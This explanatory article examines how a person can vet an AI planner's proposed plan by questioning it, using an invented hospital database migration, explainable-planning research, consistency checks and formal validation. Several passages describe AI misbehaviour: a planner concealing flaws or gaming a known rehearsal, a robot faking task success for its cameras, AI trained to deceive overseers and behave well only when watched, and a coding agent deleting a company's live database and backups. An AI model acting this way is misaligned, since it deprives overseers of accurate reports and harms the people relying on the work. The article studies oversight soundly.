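# Checking an AI's plan by asking it questions

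## What it means to check an AI's plan by asking questions

Checking an AI's plan by asking questions is a form of human oversight. An artificial intelligence (AI) system, the *planner*, finds and proposes a *plan*, which is a sequence of actions that needs a person's approval before it goes ahead. That person, the *user*, asks the planner about the plan and approves or rejects it based on the answers. The user does not see or cannot follow the *search*, which is the process the planner used to find the plan. The method matters most when the planner can find plans that the user could not have found, because the user then has nothing of their own to compare with the proposal.

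Some software engineers already work in roughly this way. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) announces a setting in which a Google coding assistant reads the code but cannot change it, asks the engineer questions to clarify the goal, and proposes a strategy for the engineer to review. Anthropic's lesson *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* similarly recommends that engineers correct a written plan before the assistant writes any code. These engineers can usually judge the plan from their knowledge of the files. When they cannot, current practice offers less guidance. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues) lists as one challenge how an agent, meaning an AI system that acts on its user's behalf, should help a human verify its behaviour.

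### A hospital moves its records

In an invented example, a hospital wants to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. Its technicians think the move would take several weeks, with both databases running side by side. The planner proposes to do it in one weekend. At ten on Friday night, ward staff can no longer edit records and start writing new orders on paper. Throughout Saturday, the planner copies the records in batches, in an unusual sequence, translating the old codes for drugs and allergies into new ones. On Sunday, it reconnects the laboratory and the pharmacy, clerks type in the paper orders, and the planner compares the number of records in the two databases. Staff log in to the new system at six on Monday morning.

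The planner found its sequence of batches by trying an enormous number of schedules, and nobody at the hospital can explain why this one fits into a weekend. The user, the hospital's head of records, may ask the planner any question before Friday.

She might check four things: the plan's steps, its predicted consequences, the search that produced it, and the planner's honesty. The steps are the easiest to check. She can read them in order and ask whether a backup comes before the copying starts, and a competent reader will notice if it does not. The consequences are harder to check because the steps may not mention them. For example, a patient may arrive at three on Sunday morning with an allergy whose record is in a half-copied batch, and no step of the plan mentions this patient. To check the search, she can ask which schedules the planner rejected and what it was trying to minimise when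 it chose this one. To check honesty, she needs to know whether the planner's answers match its own information. An honest planner can still be wrong about the consequences, but one that has computed a 5 per cent chance of losing some allergy entries and answers that the risk is negligible is dishonest even if no entries are lost.

Checking an AI's plan by asking questions means trying to find out whether the plan is safe without understanding how the planner found it. The head of records does not need to know why the batches run in that order. Reviewers of human work often lack such knowledge too. Anthropic describes traditional software work as keeping the plan in the engineer's head, so that a colleague first sees the finished change. But the head of records still has to examine the steps and especially the consequences, since that is where any harm would be.

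How much she has to rely on the planner's honesty depends on whether she can check the answer. If the planner tells her that the backup will fit on the hospital's disks, a technician can measure the disks, so she doesn't need to trust the planner. But if it tells her that no other institution's software reads the old database, she may have no way to check, and would then have to rely on the planner's honesty and knowledge.

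### Why safety is harder to confirm than success

"This plan reaches its goal" is a claim about a single outcome, that all the records are in the new database at six on Monday. Rehearsing the plan on a copy of the data can show that it is able to achieve this, and comparing the two databases on Monday can show that it did. "This plan is safe" means that no serious harm follows for any patient, at any hour, in any system that draws on the records. One bad case is enough to refute this, whereas establishing it through test cases would require covering all the possibilities, and a rehearsal inside the hospital covers very few of them.

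Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave this difference an exact form for software that builds plans by logic. One of their examples is an agent with orders to bring disk use below 90 per cent. It succeeds, by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. To rule this out they let the user state conditions that the agent must not disturb. Let W₀ describe the world before the plan starts, and let Wⱼ describe it after the j-th of n actions. The plan reaches a goal if the goal holds in Wₙ, at the end. It respects a condition C if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

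if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

θ replaces the variables in C with particular things, such as a file or a patient, and ⊨ means that the description on the left entails the statement on the right. If the plan leaves the order of some actions open, the condition must hold for every order the plan permits.

In the hospital, C might be "the doctor on duty can see this patient's allergies". C has to hold for each patient after every action of the weekend, whereas the goal concerns only Monday morning. Because the formula begins with "if", an allergy that was already missing from the old database on Friday does not count against the plan.

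For a planner of this kind, the test takes little computation. The time needed to check one action against one condition grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the condition. A planner that finds a conflict can drop the action or look for a way around it, such as archiving a file before deleting it. Safety is therefore not always hard to confirm, but the speed of this test depends on assumptions that no hospital meets: the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, nobody else changes anything in the meantime, and every action has entirely predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni also considered requiring the agent to prove, in a general logic of time, that an action is harmless before taking it. They called this more ambitious scheme elegant but rejected it as computationally intractable.

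Someone also has to think of C. *The First Law of Robotics* protects only against harms that a person has written down, and people leave things out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) attributes part of this problem to world models learned from data. The person who sets the goal may not know everything that such a model covers and may expect the system to interpret the goal with common sense, and so may not mention side effects that matter.

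Record systems have gone wrong in these ways with no AI planner involved. In October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began introducing a new electronic health record system at a medical center in Spokane, Washington. By June 2021, the software had sent more than 11,000 clinical orders to a queue that staff did not know existed, according to *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General. A doctor who signed such an order got no warning, and the order looked complete on the screen. Clinical reviewers identified 149 adverse events, two of them major. In one major event, the lost order was for follow-up psychiatric care for a patient at risk of suicide, who later needed to be hospitalized.

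The inspectors found no evidence that the supplier had given the department usable information about the queue before the launch, though the department's deputy secretary disputed their account. If the inspectors are right, no user could have asked about the queue by name. Only a broader question, such as where an order goes when the system cannot deliver it, could have revealed it.

Another fault in the same system, a coding error, attached the wrong identifiers to mail-order drugs, and these passed into a shared database. Hospitals still on the old software used that database to check new prescriptions against a patient's existing drugs and allergies. The fault went unnoticed for more than two years. VA OIG's *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024) reports that the supplier had tested whether the data reached the shared database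 but had not verified that they were accurate when the older hospitals read them. Someone who asked whether the transmission worked might therefore have been told "yes" in good faith. By September 2023, about 250,000 patients were considered at risk from this and related errors, and the department could not say which of them, if any, had been harmed.

The closest parallel to the invented weekend is the British bank TSB's move of its customer data to a new platform, which took place on 20–22 April 2018, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Bank of England said in a news release that the data "migrated successfully", but the platform immediately failed. The failure affected every branch and a significant proportion of the bank's 5.2 million customers. Normal business did not return until December, and regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. A user who had checked only whether the data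 would arrive would have got the right answer and approved the plan.

Another difficulty is that an AI planner's bad plan may read well. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agent safety, warns that in unfamiliar conditions agents can produce plans that look plausible but are unsafe, and that the written reasoning can stay coherent after a key assumption has stopped being true. It also describes plans that work only if nothing goes wrong. The head of records should therefore be less reassured by reading the steps and finding them sensible.

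### The 2016 definition and the system it assumes

The problem has had a name for ten years. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe plan identification and verification*, wrote about an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a system whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher and writer on the risks of such systems. His problem is how to supply the system with examples, instructions and answers to its queries so that three conditions hold:

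- the system can identify outcomes in which it has fulfilled the task;
- it can generate an acceptable plan for reaching some such outcome without bad side effects;
- the user can verify, through a series of further questions, that the resulting plan really is acceptable.

Yudkowsky also wanted the user to know that the system had found a safe plan. A planner could meet the first two conditions without meeting this one. The hospital's records would then move safely, but the head of records would have approved the plan without knowing it was safe. Yudkowsky measured acceptability by the user's own preferences, so the system needs at least a rough idea of them. It has to learn somehow that a lost allergy entry matters far more than a slow Monday morning. He set aside some further problems, including how to build an AGI at all and how to make it corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction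 from the people in charge of it.

The definition assumes a task-directed AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, describes this as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Moving the records by Monday is a bounded task, but making patients as healthy as possible is not, since more effort would always make them healthier. A task-directed system can also consult its user before and during the work, but according to Arbital, this is an advantage only if the system recognises that a situation is ambiguous. For example, a planner that mistakes the files of discharged patients for clutter will not ask whether to keep them.

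There may also be too little time for consultation during the work. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single command. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. When an action is that fast and that hard to undo, only questions asked before approval can help.

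It is uncertain how much consultation people will tolerate. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, one participant describes a system that explains its plans and their probable consequences, lets humans check them, and then acts. Another replies that involving a human in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical. Coding tools have moved some way towards less consultation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports an Anthropic study in which experienced users tended to stop approving each action, although the agent paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that, on several subscription plans, approval prompts have been replaced by a classifier, a program that sorts actions into permitted and blocked. These changes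 concern single actions, so a user can still question a whole plan once, at the start, as in the hospital's case.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates the gap between reaching a goal and reaching it safely with a deliberately silly example, the order to "just paint all cars pink". Most of the difficulty is in the word "just", because the system must not paint everything pink to be sure of catching every car, use a poisonous paint because it is cheaper, or alter people's brains so that they fail to notice the new colour. The entry lists plan transparency as an open problem and also raises a difficulty with the questioning itself. When a user asks how the system might in principle paint the cars, it should answer with a description rather than by planning how to talk its programmers into painting things pink.

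A task can also look successful when it has failed. In the discussion below that entry, a participant repeats a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot that had learned to recognise a block in a slot and then to produce that result. The robot put the block in a position that looked correct on its cameras but was far from the slot. The participant, who tells the story second-hand, says that information about the position of the robot's joints fixed the fault. The hospital's comparison of record counts could mislead in the same way if every record arrived but some had the wrong contents.

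There are roughly four views on whether people can check an AI's plan by asking questions. Some hold that a user can check a plan without knowing how the planner found it, as in Holden Karnofsky's example of a route planner. Others, including Yudkowsky, object that people cannot check the plans of a system far more capable than they are. A third view is that questioning works if its rules expose false answers. A fourth is that answers are useful only if something ties them to what the system knows.

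## The questions a user can ask and what the answers can show

How useful an answer is depends partly on the question. The head of records can ask what will happen over the weekend, why the plan includes one step rather than another, what it assumes, what the worst outcome would be, and what she would see if it were failing. She can also reword any of these questions, or put it to a fresh copy of the planner, which is a new session with no memory of the first conversation.

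Questions about what will happen work best when they are narrow. If a user asks how many paper orders the clerks will have to type in on Sunday and the planner answers "about 1,900", she can compare that number with the orders from recent weekends. If she asks "Will the weekend go smoothly?", the planner may just say yes, and she has nothing to compare that answer with.

### Why this step and not that one

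She may wonder why the maternity records move before those of the emergency department. Such questions are a main concern of explainable planning, the study of how planning software can justify its plans to people. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) lists six questions for a planner. Four ask why the planner did something, why it did not do what the user would have done, why its choice is more efficient, safer or cheaper, and why something cannot be done. The other two ask why the plan does or does not need changing once it is under way. Fox and colleagues point out that "why did you do A?" often means "I would have done B". They also warn against answers that state the obvious, such as "because it got me closer to the goal".

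*Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) discusses how explanations can help a user decide whether to approve a plan. A user most needs an explanation when the planner proposes something the user would not have done. Retelling the search in plain language does not help much, and neither does listing the scores the planner gave to each option. Showing that the plan is at least as good as the user's own alternative can justify it.

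To produce the comparison, Fox and colleagues propose running the original plan up to the disputed point, inserting the user's step, and having the planner finish from there. However, the planner may undo the user's step and return to its original plan. A rule against returning to the state before that step may only delay this, and the answer is then the difference in plan cost between the two plans.

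Their worked example has two rovers that must collect a rock sample, a soil sample and an image. In the planner's first plan, which takes 53 units of time, Rover0 collects the rock. When the user asks why Rover1 did not, the researchers remove Rover0's sampling action and run the planner again. The new plan takes 63 units, and Rover1 does all the work. The user then asks why Rover0 does none of it. When the planner is forced to include Rover0, it sends Rover0 to the rock, where it does nothing. These answers show only that the alternatives the planner tried were worse. The researchers found the actual reason in the problem's specification, which is that Rover0 cannot reach the soil and only Rover1's camera can take the image.

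If the head of records asks for the emergency department to go first, the planner might return a timetable that ends on Monday afternoon. She can see that this is late, but not whether the planner missed a faster timetable or found one and did not offer it. She should also choose the measure for comparing plans. Fox and colleagues note that one plan can be longer but cheaper than another, and suggest that a separate program score both on whatever measure the user cares about. For the hospital, the number of hours when doctors cannot read patients' allergies may matter more than the finishing time.

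Sometimes a step looks wrong because the user misunderstands the situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a correction to that misunderstanding. Their example is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. The tucking looks like a wasted step to a user who does not know this, and the explanation only has to tell them that moving requires a tucked arm.

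In their formal version, π is the plan, M is the user's model of the problem after the correction, C(π, M) is what the plan costs according to that model, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan the model allows. The explanation is complete if

C(π, M) = C*(M).

The method looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's understanding that would leave her unable to find a better plan than the AI's.

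Two of its assumptions do not fit the hospital: that the planner has an accurate model of what the user believes, and that the user can plan as well as the planner. The head of records could not have found the weekend schedule even if she had known everything about the databases, so she cannot confirm that no better schedule exists. The optimal plan also may not be safe. The individual corrections are still useful to her. If the planner explains that the pharmacy software does not accept new entries while it rebuilds its index, the pharmacy can test whether that is true.

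Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the planner's own model, but a planner that answers in ordinary language doesn't have this restriction. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book that develops the same approach, defines an explanation by its result, an updated picture in which the plan is the best one. A false correction could also produce that result. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) has a similar problem. It requires that the user be able to verify each explanation, but it has the questions continue until the user is satisfied, which can happen even when the plan is unsafe.

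### Assumptions, worst outcomes and signs of failure

When the head of records asks what the plan assumes, the planner might answer that nobody edits the old database after ten on Friday and that the laboratory's supplier is on call on Sunday. A program can compile such a list of assumptions for planners that work from an explicit model. Fox and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose software collects the fixed facts that the plan's actions depend on, such as which points are connected, and compares them with what the vehicle observes. At time 215 the vehicle found that two points on its route were not connected. The plan needed that connection at time 401, so the software could request a new plan before the old one failed.

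That list included only facts the model treated as fixed, and a model may lack the fact that matters, as with the queue of undelivered orders at the VA hospital. A planner that answers in words may also leave something out, so the head of records can check every assumption it names and still not know whether it has named them all.

The question about the worst outcome has the same weakness, to a greater degree. Suppose the planner answers that at worst the hospital goes back to the old database on Monday. Like any claim of safety, this is easier to refute than to confirm. The question can still help her if the planner mentions, for example, that some allergies might be unreadable for an hour. She then has a specific harm to forbid, which Weld and Etzioni's method requires.

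She can also ask what she would see by noon on Saturday if the copying were going wrong. If the planner answers, for example, that "fewer than 40 per cent of the records will have moved", it has committed in advance to a number that her technicians can check for themselves. But they can check it only after she has approved the plan, so the answer helps her only if the hospital can still go back at that point. She therefore needs to ask for the last hour at which the hospital could switch back to the old database.

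### Which answers she can test

Most answers are checkable only in part: she can test some of what they claim without trusting the planner, but not all of it.

| The planner's answer | Can she test it? | How, and what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks will type in about 1,900 paper orders on Sunday. | Yes, closely enough | She compares it with recent weekends. |
| Starting with the emergency department would delay the finish to Monday afternoon. | In part | She can check the alternative timetable, but not that every other one is as slow. |
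| The plan assumes that nobody edits the old database after ten on Friday. | In part | Technicians can lock the database. She cannot tell what else the plan assumes. |
| At worst, the hospital goes back to the old database on Monday. | In part | A rehearsal can show that going back works, but not that nothing worse can happen. |
| If copying is failing, fewer than 40 per cent of records will have moved by noon on Saturday. | In part, and late | Technicians can count the records. A failure might not show in the count. |
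| The search rejected no schedule because of a risk to patients. | No | She takes it on trust. |

When a user can check only part of an answer, the part they must take on trust is usually a claim that nothing is missing. Which answers a user can check depends on who they are and how much time they have. A pharmacist could test answers about drug codes that the head of records would have to accept on trust, and a month of rehearsals would test more than an afternoon of them.

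### Asking the same thing twice

A user who cannot check any single answer can still check whether several answers are consistent. Suppose the planner gives a 10 per cent chance that the laboratory connection fails on Sunday, a 50 per cent chance that results go missing if it does, and a 1 per cent chance that both happen. The last figure should be 10 per cent of 50 per cent, which is 5 per cent, so the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about laboratory connections. If a fresh copy of the planner answers 2, 50 and 1 per cent, the figures are consistent, but they could still be wrong, because the connection could really fail one time in five.

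Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave this method a general form. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be questions and f(x₁), f(x₂) the system's answers. A system is consistent if, for all questions,

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

P is a relation between the questions, such as "x₂ is the opposite of x₁", and a person can verify that it holds. When P holds, the relation Q must hold between the true answers. If Q fails for the system's answers, at least one of them is wrong, though the check does not show which.

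Researchers first tested for contradictions in chess, where programs already play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board should leave the rating unchanged. On 200,000 such positions, the rating moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. Letting the program search eight times as many positions for each rating reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for failures found up to nine times more than random sampling did, so a user who rewords her questions at random may well miss contradictions that a more systematic search would find.

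The language models the researchers tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, were much less consistent. When GPT-4 forecast an event and its opposite, the two probabilities added up to less than 80 or more than 120 per cent on 10.9 per cent of the pairs. On questions of the "if the connection fails" type, 58.8 per cent of its sets of answers were badly inconsistent. When the researchers instructed it to work out the opposite question before answering, its failures on opposite pairs fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. In 78 of 1,560 bail cases, GPT-3.5-turbo refused a defendant bail and then granted it after the researchers had made the criminal record worse. Because these models are now old, the results are better evidence that the method finds errors than of how consistent current systems are.

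Fluri and colleagues stated that finding no contradiction does not mean there are no errors. They also noted a problem with predictions that affect what people do. If a planner expects the head of records to reject its plan, it could truthfully answer that every allergy will be readable all weekend, because nothing will have moved. She should therefore ask what will happen if the hospital carries out the plan.

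*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether more consistent systems are also more accurate. It applied ten checks to a range of forecasting systems and compared the results with what happened. The check on conditional probabilities, used in the laboratory example, tracked accuracy closely, with correlations of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. The check on opposites had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second. A forecaster can pass several of the checks by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Adjusting a system's forecasts to make them more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate.

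If a user only repeats or rewords a question, getting the same answer is weaker evidence that it is right than it seems. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions and variants of them, such as paraphrases, translations and versions with the options shuffled. They found that about 6 per cent of the highly consistent answers were wrong, compared with about 34 per cent of the others. But highly consistent answers were so common that they still accounted for 60 per cent of all errors, and in 77.7 per cent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

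The problem can be worse with a weaker model. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time.

A fresh copy has the same training as the original, so it probably makes many of the same mistakes. Having the copy reason at length before it answers may not make its mistakes more independent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. With reasoning on, the models were wrong less often, but two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. This held in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match for the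 smaller model rose from 38 to 51 per cent.

A different model may give a better second opinion, although the evidence is mixed. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at questions on which one model gave the same wrong answer every time. A larger model from another company consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of them. But when Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, both were consistently wrong on 159 items, about 3.5 times as many as chance would produce.

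Asking the same question several times is still worth the small effort. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a language model that runs on people's own devices and whose stated confidence averaged about 99 per cent. Asking it the same question five times and comparing the answers was a better way to detect errors than relying on its stated confidence or the length of its answers.

### How far reassuring answers can lower the risk

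A calculation with invented numbers shows where repeated questioning stops helping. Suppose that one plan in ten has a serious flaw. Half of the flawed plans come from a planner that always conceals the flaw. The other half come from a planner that answers honestly but has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the flaw on each question. Questioning never raises a false alarm about a sound plan.

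Suppose that out of 1,000 plans, 900 are sound, 50 have a concealed flaw, and 50 have a flaw that the honest planner can find. After one question, the honest planner reveals 45 of its 50 flaws. The user hears a reassuring answer about the other 955 plans, of which 55 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw falls from 10 per cent to 5.8 per cent. A second question leaves, on average, 50.5 flawed plans out of 950.5, or 5.3 per cent. Further questions can never bring the chance below 50 in 950, or 5.26 per cent, because no question reveals the 50 concealed flaws.

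In general, let p be the share of plans with a flaw, c the share of those flaws that the planner always conceals, and m the chance that an honest planner misses a flaw on one question. After n reassuring answers, the chance of a flaw is

p[c + (1 − c)mⁿ] / (1 − p + p[c + (1 − c)mⁿ]).

As n grows, mⁿ shrinks towards zero, and what remains is the floor:

pc / (1 − p + pc).

Only fewer flawed plans or less concealment would lower the floor. It does not depend on m, so an honest planner that misses fewer flaws only brings the user to it sooner. If the planner concealed one flaw in ten instead of half, the floor would be 1.1 per cent. With no concealment there would be no floor, and two reassuring answers would bring the risk down to about 0.1 per cent. The user cannot learn c from the answers, because a planner that conceals a flaw gives the same answers as a planner with a sound plan.

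A planner can also conceal flaws unintentionally. If it has a false belief about the pharmacy software, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and the formula counts its flaws towards c. In the finance experiment, about 47 per cent of all wrong answers were identical across every variant (the product of the two percentages). This result gives no reason to assume that c is small, though exam questions may be a poor guide to plans.

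The assumption that sound plans never raise an alarm is also generous. Suppose instead that the planner wrongly reports a problem with a sound plan on 5 per cent of questions. Twenty reassuring answers in a row would then be less likely from a sound plan than from one with a concealed flaw, so the chance of a flaw would rise to 13.4 per cent, higher than before she asked anything. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed this effect for archaeological finds, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. It showed that further agreement could reduce confidence if one fault might have affected all the evidence.

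A test that does not depend on the planner's answers can reduce the risk below the floor. Suppose the hospital rehearses the move on copied data, and the rehearsal catches 80 per cent of the remaining flaws and passes every sound plan. Of the 50 concealed flaws, 10 survive, so the chance that a plan that passes is flawed falls to 10 in 910, or 1.1 per cent. This holds only if the rehearsal catches concealed flaws as well as it catches others. If the planner knows that the rehearsal will compare only the number of records, it may conceal flaws that leave that number unchanged. If the rehearsal caught only 40 per cent of the concealed flaws, the risk would be 3.2 per cent. The head of records would do better to choose the test herself and not tell the planner what it is.

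## The view that a plan can be checked without knowing how it was found

Drivers follow a navigation app's route without knowing how the app found it. If the map shows a ferry they don't want to take, they exclude ferries and get another route. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought people could use far more powerful planners in the same way. He debated the idea by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a founder of Skype, who was much more worried than he was about the risks of AGI (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

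In Karnofsky's picture, the user states a goal, and the system returns instructions and shows what would happen along the way and at the end. The user can then add constraints or change the goal, and the system revises its instructions. It never carries them out, just as Google Maps does not drive the car.

### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky also sketched the system as a program of a few lines. Written as a formula, it finds

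a* = the action a in A for which U(F(a, D)) is highest,

and then runs report(a*).

The first line of the program builds U, a function that scores outcomes, from whatever the user typed. Karnofsky asked only that this step interpret the user's words as well as a person would. The program then loops through A, a fixed list of all possible actions. For each action, the prediction function F uses a fixed body of data, D, to predict the outcome, and U scores that outcome. The program keeps the action if its score is the highest so far. After the loop, the last line reports the highest-scoring action.

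The report step matters most for a user who wants to check a plan. It breaks the action into its parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions. The head of records would see which records doctors are predicted to be able to read at noon on Saturday and at three on Sunday morning, and she could ask for predictions for the same times if the laboratory's supplier was late. If she then forbade any hour in which doctors couldn't read patients' allergies, U would change and the loop would run again. She would never need to know which schedules the loop had discarded.

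Karnofsky returned to the idea in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked on AI risk. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part, which contrasts a "tool" with an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best, but an agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a person. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive, because it is not an attempt to maximise anything. He accepted that a tool could misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, and that it would be extremely dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

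When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function, which he thought hid all the potential problems. Predicting the results of any action requires solving very hard problems, and Tallinn asked what would guarantee that solving them had no side effects. Karnofsky answered that anyone who compares several actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them, and that people do this safely all the time. In his view, a computer applying a formula to fixed data had no way to interfere with the world.

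A reader of the 2012 critique noticed another difficulty with F, which is that it might predict either what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program only displays it. These predictions can differ, as in the earlier example of a planner that predicts the hospital will reject its plan and so truthfully forecasts a quiet weekend.

Another reader joked about a user who types "peace on earth" and presses Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. In Karnofsky's design, the user would first have looked at the forecast for two years ahead and seen nobody in it, provided the report included that forecast. But a weekend at the hospital involves thousands of patients, dozens of hours and every system that draws on the records, so F would produce far more predictions than anyone could read, and Karnofsky's program has no line for choosing which to show. Yudkowsky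 replied in 2012 that people might be unable to judge what such a planner showed them.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. In 2011 he found it hard to imagine that trial and error could produce a general system, and expected people to understand prediction well enough to write F themselves. Developers have instead built today's most general systems by training them, and can't read the steps these systems follow as they could with a program they had written. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), Karnofsky worried that such training could teach an AI to deceive the people overseeing it, and that it might behave well only when it could be caught. This removes his 2012 reason for trusting the report. It doesn't affect his other claim, that a user doesn't need to know how the plan was found as long as she can test it in a way that doesn't rely on the planner's honesty.

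### What a certificate proves

Computer science has an exact version of that claim. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that a checker can test quickly. A problem belongs to NP if there is a fast checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is "yes" ⇔ V(x, c) accepts for some certificate c no longer than p(|x|).

|x| is the length of the input, and "fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. The definition places no condition on where c comes from. A certificate that someone found by guessing is as good as one that took a year of searching.

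Suppose the hospital has 30 batches of records, and the time each one takes depends on which batch came before it. The hospital needs to know whether any order fits into the 56 hours between ten on Friday night and six on Monday morning. There are about 2.65 × 10³² possible orders. A computer checking a trillion per second would need more than eight trillion years to try them all, although cleverer methods can skip most of them. Once the planner has proposed an order, the head of records only has to look up how long each of the 30 batches takes in that order and add up the times. If the total is 54 hours, the order fits. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems in NP, no method of finding answers is anywhere near as fast as checking them, but nobody has proved it.

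The definition guarantees short certificates only for "yes" answers. If the planner claims that no order takes less than 50 hours, there may be no short certificate for that claim. Safety claims often have the same form. A patient's name and an hour are enough to certify that someone's allergies become unreadable, but there may be no short certificate that every patient's allergies stay readable throughout.

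### Validating a plan step by step

Some claims of safety are nevertheless easy to check if the planner works from an explicit model. Howey, Long and Fox described a program called VAL in 2004 that validates plans written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. In the simplest kind of model, a state is a set of facts. Each action a has a set of facts it needs, pre(a), a set it deletes, del(a), and a set it adds, add(a). The validator begins with the starting state s₀ and goes through the actions in order. For the i-th action it tests whether

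pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁,

which means that everything the action needs is true at that point. If so, it computes the next state:

sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ).

After the last action, it tests whether the goal holds. A three-action version of the hospital's plan might start with two facts, "old database open" and "allergies readable", and have the goal "records copied".

| Action | Needs | Deletes | Adds | Facts afterwards |
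|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the old database | open | open | locked | locked, allergies readable |
| Back it up | locked | nothing | backup exists | locked, backup exists, allergies readable |
| Copy the records | locked, backup exists | nothing | records copied | locked, backup exists, records copied, allergies readable |

The plan is valid. If the planner had put the copying before the backup, the validator would have stopped at the second action and reported the missing fact. The validator can also confirm that "allergies readable" is in every row, the kind of condition Weld and Etzioni wanted users to be able to impose.

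Finding plans is much harder. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a model of this kind allows any plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Part of the reason is the number of states, which can reach 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, in a model with 40 facts.

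Some plans are too long to serve as certificates. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves, and every extra disc roughly doubles the number. A validator has to check every move, although a weak checker can sometimes avoid this by questioning a powerful prover in an interactive proof. The hospital's plan has to fit into a weekend, which limits its length but not the number of situations it might start from. If the hospital is unsure about 30 independent facts, such as whether an outside clinic still uses the old database, there are more than a billion possible starting states, and a plan that is valid from one of them may fail from another.

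The validator also checks the plan only against the model, even where the model is wrong. Suppose locking the real database stops doctors from reading it as well as editing it, but the model leaves out the effect on reading. "Allergies readable" would then remain in every row of the table, and the validator would pass a plan that left doctors without allergy information from Friday night onwards.

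### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to apply the same approach to AI systems that act in the world at large. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose combining a world model, which describes mathematically how a system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then has to produce a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Such a proof can concern probabilities. For a plan π and a world model W, it might establish that

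P_W(harm | π) ≤ ε,

where ε is a risk that the user is willing to accept. A checker could confirm this without following the search for the plan, or even the search for the proof.

Programmers already do something similar on a smaller scale. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, suggests formally verifying that a set of security policies is consistent and achieves its purpose, or that an automated contract limits someone's liability to a certain amount. He expects such problems to be easier than formalising mathematical research. A reader adds that Google and Amazon have used related methods for well over a decade. But Cook says a proof about security policies holds "given certain assumptions", and in the hospital most of the danger would come from the assumptions.

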